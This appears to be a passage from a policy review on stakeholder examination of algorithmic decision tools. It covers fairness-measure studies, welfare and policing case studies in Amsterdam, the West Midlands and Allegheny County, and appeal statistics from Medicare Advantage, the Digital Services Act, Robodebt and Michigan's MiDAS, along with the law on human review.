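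Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether admissions decisions improved afterwards. They considered judging decisions by students' final grades or job offers, but the university did not collect its graduates' job details and had no later information about applicants who went elsewhere. Final grades were also too uniformly high to distinguish between students.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

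Some of these participants found the statistical measures of fairness too difficult. A faculty member said that this part of the exercise was "a bit above me", and the discussion moved on to diversity and social class. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, gave people more time and help with such measures. In individual sessions of nearly two hours, people with no AI training examined a model that rated loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. They chose which facts about applicants the model should not discriminate on, chose a measure of fairness for each, and said how much unfairness they would tolerate.

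The analysis covers 26 participants, who chose 128 pairs of facts and measures. The table shows seven of the options.

| Measure | What it requires | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | Changing one fact about an applicant, such as age, leaves the rating the same | 31 |
| Custom measure | Whatever the participant specifies, usually a combination of other measures | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | Among people who really are good risks, each group is equally likely to get a good rating | 20 |
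| Conditional statistical parity | Groups get good ratings equally often when their members are alike in relevant ways, such as the size of the loan | 18 |
| Consistency | Similar applicants get similar ratings | 18 |
| Equalised odds | Groups have equal chances of a good rating among good risks, and also among bad risks | 10 |
| Demographic parity | Groups get good ratings equally often | 0 |

None of the participants chose demographic parity, although it is one of the fairness measures that experts use most. Experts who work with this set of loan records tend to check for discrimination only by age, gender and whether the applicant is a foreign worker. The participants picked about six facts each to check, and together they picked 19 of the 20 available. Fifteen wanted to check that the model did not discriminate by whether an applicant had given a telephone number, and one of them explained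 that this was irrelevant to a loan.

The participants also set strict limits. For the most common pairs, they tolerated average deviations of 3% to 6% from a perfectly fair result, while experts often allow 10% or 20%. But the participants faced no consequences for being strict, whereas a lender that sets a stricter limit on one measure may do worse on another or make less accurate predictions. Luo and colleagues told participants that measures could conflict and let them rank their priorities again, and ten of the 26 changed their ranking. The comparison with experts is also indirect, because it relies on published practice rather than on experts who did the same task.

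The study shows that lay people can raise concerns that a standard check would leave out, but not that a group of them could agree on what the lender should do. Each participant worked alone with a researcher, and Luo and colleagues warn that negotiations over such choices could end in deadlock. Four further participants rejected the focus on how ratings differed between groups and cared instead about which facts a lender should use to judge whether someone can repay. The researchers left these four out of the main analysis.

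### Finding a planted bias

Researchers can plant a bias in an algorithm and check whether people find it, whereas preferences have no right answer to check against. For *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a dashboard for examining an algorithm that suggests vacancies to job seekers. They invented 10,000 candidates and planted biases related to age, gender and fluency in the local language. Thirty-five human resources employees and 35 job seekers each chose a characteristic, such as age, and named the group that fared worst.

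Forty-two of the 70 participants answered correctly, 14 gave unclear answers, typically naming "gender" without saying which gender, and 14 were wrong. Successful participants tended to be younger and to have spent longer on the tasks. Scores on a test of how well participants understood the dashboard made no detectable difference, and neither did being a human resources employee.

The dashboard displayed the worst-scoring groups, so a participant could find a bias by pointing to one of them, without understanding the measures. Even after people had used the dashboard, their median score on the test was only 43%. Those who spent longer may have done better because they were more careful, so a longer session might not help. Everyone saw a biased algorithm, so the study can't show how often people would have reported bias in a fair one.

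Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. Those who already felt familiar with fairness measures rated their understanding higher (a correlation of 0.51, where 1 would be a perfect match), but self-rated understanding was only weakly correlated with test results (0.26). Verheyden and colleagues worry that people who are confident but mistaken could steer a group towards the wrong conclusion. They suggest giving participants a short test and weighting their opinions by their scores. This could give too little weight to a job seeker who misreads a chart but knows why people like her have gaps in their employment. They also suggest using the test to find out what people have misunderstood and then explaining it to them, which avoids that problem.

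### Mapping a welfare tool from a public register

Outsiders examining a real tool may have much less information. Some Dutch cities publish registers that describe the algorithms they use. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied one city's entry on Avola. This software applies the written rules on welfare benefits to a person's data and recommends whether the person is eligible. A caseworker then decides.

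Eight people took part in the study: four municipal employees, two staff members from the municipal ombudsman, which mediates between citizens and the city, and two people from civil society organisations. Six of them joined the mapping workshops. The researchers had drawn a map of Avola and the bodies around it, mainly from the register, and gave each participant a large printed copy. Participants worked alone for 40 minutes, correcting the map and answering questions about it, then spent another 40 comparing notes. The municipal employees worked separately from the others.

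People noticed different gaps in the map depending on their jobs. The municipal employees added the politicians who approve the tool. The civil society staff asked who had carried out the city's risk assessments of the tool, when, and whether they still applied to the current version. The register recorded only that the assessments existed. The ombudsman's staff added least and doubted that such a map suited their work, which starts from how a citizen is affected. One of them called the link between citizen and caseworker "the only human connection" on the map, and added that a check of someone's personal data could fail because the data were out of date.

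De Troya and colleagues used these contributions to work out how harm might occur. In one scenario, an outdated record leads Avola to recommend refusing a benefit. The caseworker accepts the recommendation because she believes the software merely applies the law. The claimant complains, and the complaint goes back to the same caseworker. If nobody compares complaints across cases, the city won't learn that the same fault has affected other people.

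The researchers also read the city's assessment of Avola's effect on fundamental rights, which the register did not include. In response to a question about how it measured errors, the city wrote that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. This is perhaps the most worrying finding, and it came from the document rather than the discussion. A city that doesn't count errors has little basis for calling them rare.

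The scenarios are hypothetical, and nobody checked whether any claimant had lost a benefit in this way. The study reports no change to Avola. No claimants took part. The ombudsman's staff and the civil society organisations know about claimants' problems from their work, but they may not know which letters people fail to understand or why someone gives up on a complaint.

### Discussing a single case

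A reviewer who agrees with only part of a tool's reasoning usually still has to accept or reject its whole answer. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built a system that lets a person and an AI discuss the points where they disagree. They tested it on predictions of whether applicants would get into a graduate programme.

The person first estimates how much each aspect of an application, such as academic record or research ability, raises or lowers the chance of an offer. A prediction model trained for the task makes its own estimates. If the person thinks an applicant's grades add 50 percentage points and the model estimates 10, but they agree about research ability, the discussion can focus on the grades. A language model conducts the conversation using evidence from the prediction model, and it may challenge the person's reasons as well as explain its own.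 Either side can revise its estimates before the person makes a final prediction.

The participants had all been admitted to graduate programmes themselves. They made more accurate predictions with this system than with a conventional assistant that explained its recommendations, and they were better at relying on the AI when it was right and not when it was wrong. Ma and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and say only that the approach has the potential to improve decisions.

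Ma and colleagues deliberately included some cases on which people and the AI were each right only about 50% to 55% of the time. The result may not carry over to a tool that is right 95% of the time, and they think discussion may be unnecessary when either side is already very good at the task. Letting the AI change its answer is also risky, because a confident reviewer could get it to drop a correct answer and lose the disagreement that might have made her look again.

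Accuracy here also meant predicting what an admissions office would decide, and Zhang's participants questioned decisions of just this kind.

In practice, people discuss decisions with each other more often than they debate with a machine. Ma and colleagues cite an experiment by Chiang and colleagues on predicting reoffending, in which the AI offered suggestions but took no part in the discussion.

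In other studies that Ma and colleagues cite, online discussion made crowdworkers' answers more accurate. The evidence from professional teams is less direct. The child protection teams in the Colorado trial discussed every report, with or without a risk score, so the trial measured the effect of giving a team the score but can't show how teams compare with single workers.

### Shared mistakes, loud voices and missing information

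One objection to deliberation is that people who share a background may share a mistake and become surer of it by talking. All the students in Zhang's study had been admitted to the programme and enrolled, and a rejected applicant might have pointed to a different flaw. A wider range of participants might help, but people in different roles don't necessarily know different things. The human resources employees and job seekers did about equally well at finding the planted bias, but in the Dutch workshops each profession noticed gaps that the others had missed. This suggests choosing participants for what they are likely to know.

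Another objection is that senior or forceful people can dominate. Zhang and colleagues separated faculty from students for this reason, but they did not expect the hierarchy among the faculty. One faculty member was hurt by a colleague's argument for using the GRE, which she thought would disadvantage Indigenous applicants with little access to test preparation. She looked away from the screen and told the researchers only afterwards, in private. She also mentioned differences in seniority within the group. Discussion of gender and ethnicity stalled among the faculty, though some spoke more openly about ethnic diversity in individual interviews.

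Organisers can reduce this problem by asking people to record their views before the discussion, as Zhang and colleagues did, or by letting them comment later under a pseudonym. Either method can change the group's conclusion only if somebody then raises the unspoken objection with the others. Organisers must also decide how much each group's opinion counts. Zhang and colleagues mention a voting system that weights votes by type of stakeholder, but choosing the weights still requires deciding whose interests matter more.

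Critics can also object that participants see only what the organisers show them. Zhang and colleagues chose the 18 facts, and their facilitator broke ties. De Troya and colleagues drew the first map and merged the participants' versions into the final one. Participants noticed some omissions, such as the essays and details of the risk assessments, but they could ask only about gaps they had reason to suspect. The register, for example, did not indicate that the city had no error figures. It would help to give participants the underlying documents and let them request further analysis before they make recommendations, though this takes time and requires a cooperative organisation.

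### Whether later decisions improve

Few studies measure whether deliberation leads to better decisions later. Of the studies described here, only the one by Ma and colleagues reports an effect on decision accuracy, and it measured predictions people made during the experiment. The others record what people noticed, preferred or understood. Some public bodies have halted or changed a tool after a consultation, which shows that deliberation can influence what they do, but the new arrangement may be better or worse than the old one.

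A university could test this by asking several committees to judge the same old applications, having half the committees examine a model of past decisions, and then giving all of them a second set of applications. If the committees that had examined the model then relied less than the others did on a test they considered unfair, the exercise would have changed their behaviour. To show that their decisions were also more accurate, the university would need to know how the applicants later did, including those it had rejected.

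In a simpler test, researchers could plant faults in a tool, have some people examine it together and others examine it alone, then count the faults they found and the false alarms they raised. For a fair comparison, both groups would need the same total working time. A two-hour discussion among five people takes ten person-hours, and five people examining different parts of the tool alone might find more faults in that time.

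## Public bodies that let stakeholders examine a tool

Some public bodies have let outsiders examine a tool, and a few have published enough for us to follow what happened. A case report can show who found a flaw and what the organisation did next, but not how often this happens. Suppose 100 agencies consult people about a tool, and ten change it as a result. If those ten publish their records but only ten of the other 90 do, consultation will appear to lead to changes half the time instead of a tenth of the time. A case report also can't show what would have happened without the examination, since the developers might have found the flaw themselves or dropped the tool for another reason.

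Amsterdam scrapped a model for detecting welfare fraud, and police in England's West Midlands paused a tool for predicting violence. Allegheny County consulted people about its child protection tool and went ahead with it.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam investigates some applications for welfare benefits because it suspects that the applicant isn't entitled to them. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes Smart Check as a tool to help staff decide which applications to investigate. Trouw's *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI* recounts how biased algorithms harmed innocent people in earlier Dutch attempts to detect benefit fraud. According to reporting published by the Pulitzer Center, Amsterdam's welfare department believed it could prevent fraud while protecting citizens' rights, and it spent a lot of time and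 money following the best practices emerging at the time. The register lists three assessments, covering data protection, human rights and ethics.

The project began in 2021. According to a summary by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, tests revealed bias, and the city revised the model and then tried the new version on real applications. Some biases remained in this pilot, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system. The project ended in September 2023, according to the register.

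The published accounts differ slightly on why the city stopped. According to the fund's summary, it stopped because bias remained, while the Pulitzer Center's page reports that the system proved neither fair nor effective in the pilot. A city might keep revising an unfair model that catches a lot of fraud, but it has little reason to keep one that is also ineffective. The case is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that a public body will give up a useful tool for the sake of fairness.

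It is better evidence for the value of a pilot. The city evidently thought the revised model was good enough to try on real applicants, and only the trial showed that it was not. During the trial, however, a biased model assessed some people who had applied for help. We know about the failure in some detail because the city was open about it. In response to a public records request, the city gave MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and Trouw several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real applicants.

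No test or pilot could settle whether a city should score benefits applicants at all. Someone who lives on benefits may object to software treating them as a suspect, and that objection would still apply if the model treated men and women identically.

### A violence prediction tool in the West Midlands

West Midlands Police led the National Data Analytics Solution, a project funded by Britain's Home Office to build analytical tools for several police forces. One tool would score everyone already known to the police on their risk of committing a first serious offence with a gun or knife within two years. It drew on records of crimes, custody, intelligence and organised crime groups. Its indicators included how often someone had been a victim of crime and how closely they were linked to people charged with serious violence.

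An ethics committee advised the force and the police and crime commissioner, the elected official who oversees the force, on such tools. *Ethical review to support responsible artificial intelligence*, an evaluation of the committee's influence, describes members from universities, industry, policing, and the public and voluntary sectors. One was a defence lawyer. None of these categories is for people the tool would score. The committee's chair, the legal academic Marion Oswald, also sat on a governance group for the project, which let her see it early but made her less of an outsider.

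When the tool came to the committee in November 2019, the project team thought it was nearly ready for use. In the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019), the team reported that 54% of people flagged as high-risk in the West Midlands went on to commit such an offence, compared with 74% in West Yorkshire. This measure is called precision. The team told the committee that it had found no significant problems with the data, and that wrong forecasts would have minimal effect on anyone's rights because officers would still use their own judgement.

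By March 2020, the team had found coding errors that made the tool unusable. An internal reviewer from outside the project had already checked the method and the results, but the recommendations the team passed on from the review concerned the choice of model and training data. The reviewer had apparently missed the errors, and the committee could hardly have found them in a briefing note.

The committee asked what the failure meant. Because of Covid-19, members responded by email instead of meeting, according to the agenda in the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2020), so this stage was closer to a collection of individual opinions than a discussion. In the comments and replies published by the Commissioner, one member pointed out that the team had started looking for a new version of the problem without first working out why the old one had failed. Perhaps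 police records don't contain the facts needed to predict violence. The committee advised the team to investigate this possibility and come back with a plan. The team welcomed the comments on the limits of prediction and said it would turn the tool into more of an aid to existing decisions.

The same exchange shows how hard it can be for a committee to get usable figures. A member asked about another of the project's tools, which searched police records for signs of modern slavery. The team replied that its recall, the share of true cases it found, was 60.6%, and that the share it missed was 17.02%. But a tool that finds 60.6% of true cases misses 39.4%, so the second figure must be a share of something else, or a mistake. The committee asked the team to give whole numbers in future: how many people the tool would identify, how many of those it would identify wrongly, and how many true cases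 it would miss.

### The vote to reject it

The violence tool returned in July 2020 in what the minutes call a radically different form. It now picked out the 100 people it rated most likely to commit serious violence, and police would need their own justification before acting. It could also help a force rank people already on its list of concerns. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Minutes and Advice* (2020) records that members asked how useful it would be and why the team considered its precision sufficient. Superintendent Nick Dale answered that early results were better than the force's own decisions. One member saw the sense in using it to rank an existing list, but called its accuracy for individuals "clearly very low". Another complained that the committee kept raising the same concerns while the project seemed to move forward regardless, and several members agreed.

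The committee voted unanimously to advise rejection. It said the team had not shown how the tool would improve decisions about young people at risk of serious violence, or why its accuracy was good enough. It also wanted detailed safeguards for how police would treat the people the tool picked out, since heavy-handed action could harm them and fall disproportionately on some groups. Dale's comparison with the force's own decisions was a reasonable but partial answer to the question about accuracy, because a tool that is more precise than officers can still do more harm if it leads police to intervene with more people or more harshly.

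The committee gave advice on seven projects that day. It approved one with minor amendments and two with major ones, asked for more information on three, and rejected this one. The agenda published by the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner allowed only 45 minutes for an update and discussion on the national project, which covered three tools. The committee asked that all future papers explain what police would do with a tool's output, describe the statistics in lay terms, and include legal advice.

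At the same meeting, the force's own analysts reported that they had dropped another idea for predicting violence from reports of community tension, because they had found no link strong enough to build a model on. The committee had no advice to give because testing had already ruled the idea out.

### What the committee's advice achieved

The committee had no binding powers. It made recommendations to the commissioner and the chief constable (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, *Ethics Committee*, 2019). Gibbons, in *National police data ethics committee could help build public trust*, nevertheless credits it with real power. One likely reason is that the commissioner publishes its papers and minutes, so a chief constable who ignored a unanimous vote would do so publicly. Dale had also assured members that the tool would not go ahead until the committee had considered it, but did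 not promise that its advice would be followed.

In the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *National Data Analytics Solution* (2022), a briefing for the committee's November 2021 meeting, the project team said the tool had been paused because it involved predictive analytics. The committee had advised the team to discontinue the tool because of concerns about benefit, accuracy and safeguards, not prediction as such. The vote probably contributed to the pause, but the tool had already lost its original purpose because of the coding errors, and the papers don't show how much each mattered.

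The team came back with a dashboard about violent crime that made no predictions but still sorted named people into three categories. People recorded as an offender or suspect in a recent violent offence were "involved", or "high harm" if they ranked in the top 10% for the seriousness and recency of their offences. A person never suspected of violence could be classed as "connected" if they had been an offender or suspect in another crime and were directly linked to someone with a recent violent offence on record. Removing the forecast eliminated inaccurate predictions, but not the risk that police would pay more attention to someone because of the people they knew.

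At the committee's request, the team was preparing case studies showing how police might use each category. It also planned a disclaimer on the first screen to remind users that the dashboard should not replace their judgement. Such reminders may have little effect, since professionals in the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment followed a discriminatory tool just as often after a warning.

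The evaluation of the committee drew on 26 interviews. Oswald led the research herself. She knew the committee better than any outsider could, but she also had an interest in its reputation.

### Allegheny County's consultation

Allegheny County's consultation did not change the basic plan for its tool. In a 2019 public document, the county said community engagement had been a priority throughout the project. It counted six meetings about the tool, three of them early on to collect feedback from "key external stakeholders". It also commissioned an ethical review from two outside academics, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, and evaluations of how the tool was introduced and what it achieved. Many agencies do less, and the county regarded the process as a model of responsible practice.

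Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, quote this account and dispute what the county meant by "community". They analysed 22 documents, eight of them from Allegheny, about three American cases. The stakeholders named in the county's process evaluation were its own staff and managers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Families whose records the tool would use do not appear as participants in any of the documents.

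The recorded discussion was also narrow. People at the meetings asked whether the tool would collect or share new data about families, and presenters replied that it used only data the county already held. That was a proper privacy question, but it did not cover a more basic objection. Families who rely on public services leave more records, so a tool that treats those records as signs of danger may treat poverty as a sign of bad parenting. Pandey and Saxena find no official document that considers and answers this objection.

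In their ethical review, Dare and Gambrill argued that it would be hard to justify not using the most accurate predictor available, since a less accurate one would leave more children in danger. This is a serious argument if the tool predicts danger, but it predicts removals. If officials watch poor families more closely, the tool could predict removals very accurately and still exaggerate the danger to poor children.

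The critique has weaknesses. Families may have attended even if a document doesn't mention them, and the advocacy groups may have spoken for them. Pandey and Saxena set out to include one document written by a community organisation for each case, but their list contains none for Allegheny. For the objection about poverty, they rely on separate research with affected families, published in 2019 by Anna Brown and colleagues. Rhema Vaithianathan, who had led the report on developing Allegheny's tool, was a co-author of that research, so at least one of the people behind the tool knew of the objection by 2019, when the tool had been in use for three years.

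Pandey and Saxena also argue that the county settled the important choices in 2014, when it invited bids for decision-support tools. This is plausible, because once an agency has sought bids and chosen a tool, people at a meeting can influence how it works more easily than whether it should exist. But Pandey and Saxena don't quote the tender, so they don't show which choices the county had already made. Their evidence about who took part is much stronger than their evidence about when the decisions became final.

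### Timing, information, membership and power

All three bodies examined their tools before relying on them fully, so timing alone cannot explain why only two of the tools stopped. What each organisation was still willing to reconsider may matter more. Amsterdam ran a pilot whose results could count against the model, and the West Midlands committee had "reject" among its options. Allegheny collected feedback at its early meetings, but nothing in the published account suggests the county offered participants a choice about whether to proceed.

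The examiners also had very different information. Amsterdam could see how its model treated real applicants. The West Midlands committee depended on what the project team told it, which in 2019 included precision figures for a tool with undiscovered coding errors. But because the same people met every few months, they could keep asking questions and noticed when the team had not answered an earlier one, which people at a one-off public meeting could not do.

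The West Midlands committee was able to press the police on statistics, law and safeguards. But it did not include the people whom the tool would score, so its members might have missed things that a young person with a police record would know, such as how it feels when officers visit because of something a cousin did. In Allegheny, caseworkers could say whether the tool suited their work, and service providers could describe families' problems, but neither group faced the consequences of a high score.

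Pandey and Saxena consider legal power decisive, and their best example is Oakland, California. The city council there may approve new surveillance technology only after considering a privacy commission's advice and deciding that the benefits outweigh the costs. They describe this as a binding power to refuse, but the council holds that power and the commission only advises it. The commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff. A lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents the commission had requested, which would limit the value of its legal right to be consulted.

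The West Midlands case suggests that a committee can have influence without legal power, at least where its advice is public and the organisation has agreed to listen. It doesn't refute Pandey and Saxena, who write about the power of affected communities rather than appointed experts. The tool was also already failing, so a better test of a committee's influence would be advice against a tool that worked well and that the police badly wanted.

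### Who found each flaw

| Flaw | What revealed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam: bias in the first version | Technical testing | The city revised the model |
| Amsterdam: bias after the revision, including against women | A pilot on real applications | The city scrapped the model |
| West Midlands: coding errors | The project team's own checks | The team redesigned the tool |
| West Midlands: no convincing case for the redesigned tool | Deliberation, using figures from testing | The committee advised rejection, and the tool was later on hold |
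| Allegheny: poverty may count as a sign of danger | Research with affected families, outside the county's meetings | No answer in the official documents that Pandey and Saxena examined |

Technical testing found flaws that someone could measure or trace in the code. Deliberation worked better for questions about the tool's purpose and consequences. The committee could learn from a test how many people the tool would flag wrongly, but not whether that number was acceptable or what officers should be allowed to do to those people.

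Several of these flaws needed both data analysis and stakeholders' judgment. A bias test compares only the groups someone has thought to compare, and someone must decide how large a difference is too large. In Amsterdam, people who had dealt with the welfare office could have helped choose the groups and set the acceptable difference, but only data could show whether the revision had worked. In Allegheny, analysts could measure how much records of public benefits raise a family's score, and therefore how much the objection about poverty matters in practice, but their analysis could not determine whether the county should use those records.

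Neither kind of examination before launch would probably have caught the database fault that later put wrong scores on Allegheny's screens. Families knew their own history with the county, but they could not report the wrong scores because they never saw them.

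## Appeals, complaints and the legal right to human review

An appeal lets the affected person point out a mistake after the decision. Suppose an agency refuses someone a benefit because its records still list a job she left in March. She can send in her final payslip, and an official can decide again with information that neither the tool nor the first reviewer had.

For this to work, she has to learn of the decision and the reasons for it, and appeal in time. Someone must then take a fresh look at her evidence and correct the mistake before the delay does lasting harm. The process can fail at any of these steps. Families in Allegheny never learn their scores, and in the Dutch scenario about welfare software, the complaint goes back to the caseworker who made the original decision.

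### Refusals of care in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that the American government pays to insure people on Medicare, its health programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Members often need their insurer's approval before treatment, and insurers may use AI to review requests. The published figures combine decisions by software and by staff, so they are better evidence about appeals than about how often software is wrong.

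*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the American health policy organisation KFF, reports that insurers refused 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those, or about 380,000. Nobody appealed against the other 3.6 million or so refusals.

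KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has the newest figures. In 2025, six large insurers, which cover 69% of Medicare Advantage members, reversed an average of 67% of appealed refusals of non-urgent requests. The figures for the two years cover different insurers and requests, so we can't conclude that reversals became less common. We also don't know what share of refusals people appealed in 2025, because the new rules do not require insurers to publish the number of appeals.

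Appeals succeed more often for some kinds of care than for others. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined requests for short-term care in skilled nursing facilities. In June 2024, patients and their doctors appealed 18% of refusals, and insurers reversed 95% of the refusals that were appealed. The American Hospital Association gives much lower reversal rates for inpatient rehabilitation (43%) and long-term hospital care (36%).

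The threat of outside review may encourage insurers to reconsider refusals properly. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Two other markets that KFF examined don't have this automatic review, and insurers there reversed 47% and 43% of appealed refusals in 2025. The inspector general has suggested that automatic review may help explain why Medicare Advantage insurers reverse a larger share. But they might also make more mistakes in the first place.

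### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

At the 2024 rates, patients would appeal against 115 of every 1,000 refusals and win about 93 times. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake and every upheld refusal was right, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 9%, if the 885 that patients didn't appeal against were all right, to 98%, if those were all wrong.

Patients who appeal probably have better cases than those who don't, since people are more likely to make the effort when they or their doctors expect to win. But some people with strong cases may be too ill to appeal or may not know how. A reversal also does not always mean the first decision was wrong. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later.

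To estimate the error rate, someone has to examine a random sample of decisions, including those nobody appealed. The inspector general did this for refusals in an earlier report. The sample was 250 refusals that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in one week of June 2019, according to Mondaq's *Medicare Advantage OIG Report Finds Improper Denials*. Coding experts reviewed the cases, and doctors examined the medical records. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In the same year, insurers reversed more than 80% of the refusals that patients appealed.

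The audit also gives a rough idea of how many mistakes appeals miss. If 13% of refusals were wrong, 130 in every 1,000 would be mistakes. Patients appealed against only 7.5% of refusals in 2019, or 75 in every 1,000, so even if every appeal had corrected one of those mistakes, 55 would have remained.

Even a complete audit of refusals would miss wrongful approvals. Insurers fully approved 48.7 million requests in 2024, and a patient has no reason to appeal against an approval, even if the treatment is unnecessary. Similarly, a child is unlikely to appeal when a report to a child protection hotline is wrongly left uninvestigated.

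### Appeals against platforms in the EU

Under the Digital Services Act, users in the EU can challenge a platform's decision to remove a post, make it less visible or suspend an account. They first complain to the platform. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have challenged 165 million decisions in this way, and platforms have reversed 30% of them.

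Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up figures from the reports that very large platforms filed for the second half of 2025. The platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed their original decision in 39.1% of them, though the rates varied widely.

| Platform | Complaints | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
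| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

A platform may have a low reversal rate because its first decisions are good or because it rarely admits a mistake. Platforms may suspend people who repeatedly make unfounded complaints, and fear of suspension may deter some users from complaining. YouTube reported about 1.5 million such suspensions in the half-year.

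TikTok's figures show how difficult it is to infer an error rate. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that the company removed about 112 million items in the same half-year, roughly seven for every complaint it received. TikTok said automated systems handled 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and that 97.6% of those decisions were later confirmed as accurate. This implies about 2.5 million wrong automated removals, yet TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints. Both figures could be right, because users also complain about decisions other than removals. But outsiders can't treat either figure as a measure of TikTok's error rate unless the company explains how it checked accuracy.

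People who report illegal content can also complain if a platform leaves it up. An investigation by HateAid, which helps victims of online abuse, found that 24% of internal complaints about negative decisions succeeded in 2024, but only 7.2% in 2025. Arimont, a member of the European Parliament, cited these figures in a question to the European Commission, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026).

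Users who lose a complaint can go to an independent dispute body, but few do. Maynard counted 14,989 disputes in the half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. The bodies decided 7,770 and ruled against the platform in 85.5% of those.

Some of these rulings may reveal little about the original decision. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest dispute bodies, says in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that platforms often fail to send it the disputed content. When this happens, it rules for the user by default, so nobody has reviewed the decision afresh. The Act also does not make the ruling binding on the platform. The Centre adds that platforms need to ensure that users can challenge account suspensions.

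### When winning an appeal leaves the fault in place

A successful appeal may not stop the same mistake from happening again, even to the same person. Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026) cites the board chair of a trade association for American nursing homes, who said that he had to help residents of his own homes appeal up to 12 times to continue their stays, and that they won every time.

A single appeal also can't reveal a pattern across cases. The inspector general found that insurers refused 40% of nursing home residents' requests for skilled nursing care, compared with 11% of everyone else's, and recommended that the government regularly collect data on individual requests to spot such differences.

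In Australia, the Robodebt scheme continued for years after people had begun to win appeals against it. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the scheme often spread a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight. If she had truthfully claimed benefits while out of work, she could seem to have hidden her earnings, and she would have to find old payslips to prove otherwise.

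The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that government lawyers had doubted the legality of income averaging as early as 2014. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge these rulings at a higher level, where a decision would have been public and carried more weight. It could therefore accept defeat in one case and keep using the same method in others.

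A challenge to the method itself finally exposed the scheme. Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service, brought two test cases in the Federal Court in 2019. The department reduced the first claimant's debt to zero, which left the court with little to decide. In the second case, the government conceded in November 2019 that Deanna Amato's debt had no valid legal basis, and it stopped relying on averaging alone that month. The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

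Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a system it introduced in October 2013. MiDAS could spread earnings over a whole quarter and treat the resulting mismatch as a sign of fraud. It sent people questionnaires, often through online accounts they no longer checked, and could find them guilty of fraud if they did not answer within ten days. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits. Many people learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refunds or part of their wages, often after the deadline to appeal had passed.

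Lawyers who represented many claimants could more easily see the pattern. Claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated findings of fraud later that year. It then reviewed 22,427 of these findings and reversed about 93%. This reversal rate is a much better estimate of the error rate than an appeal statistic, because the agency re-examined cases whether or not the person had appealed.

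Both agencies could have found the fault by comparing cases. In Australia, repeated defeats on the same point gave officials a clear reason to suspend the method and check the other debts. In Michigan, many cases never reached an appeal because the people affected were not properly notified.

### What counts as human involvement in law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

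The right to human review depends largely on how much a person must contribute before a decision is no longer solely automated. Under official guidance, human involvement must be more than a "token gesture", and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this standard to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said staff had reviewed the cases, but did not convince the court that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

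Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for banks. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. A company therefore can't avoid Article 22 merely because someone at another company signs the refusal. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their data were used to reach an automated result, which they need in order to know what to contest.

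The EDPS goes further, though it says it is not interpreting the law. It thinks an organisation whose staff rely heavily on a tool's recommendations should presume that the tool is acting alone and provide effective oversight. But frequent agreement does not by itself show heavy reliance, because a careful reviewer will also usually agree with an accurate tool.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess claims for public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article gives people affected by a decision the right to appeal it or sets a minimum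 share of errors that overseers must catch.

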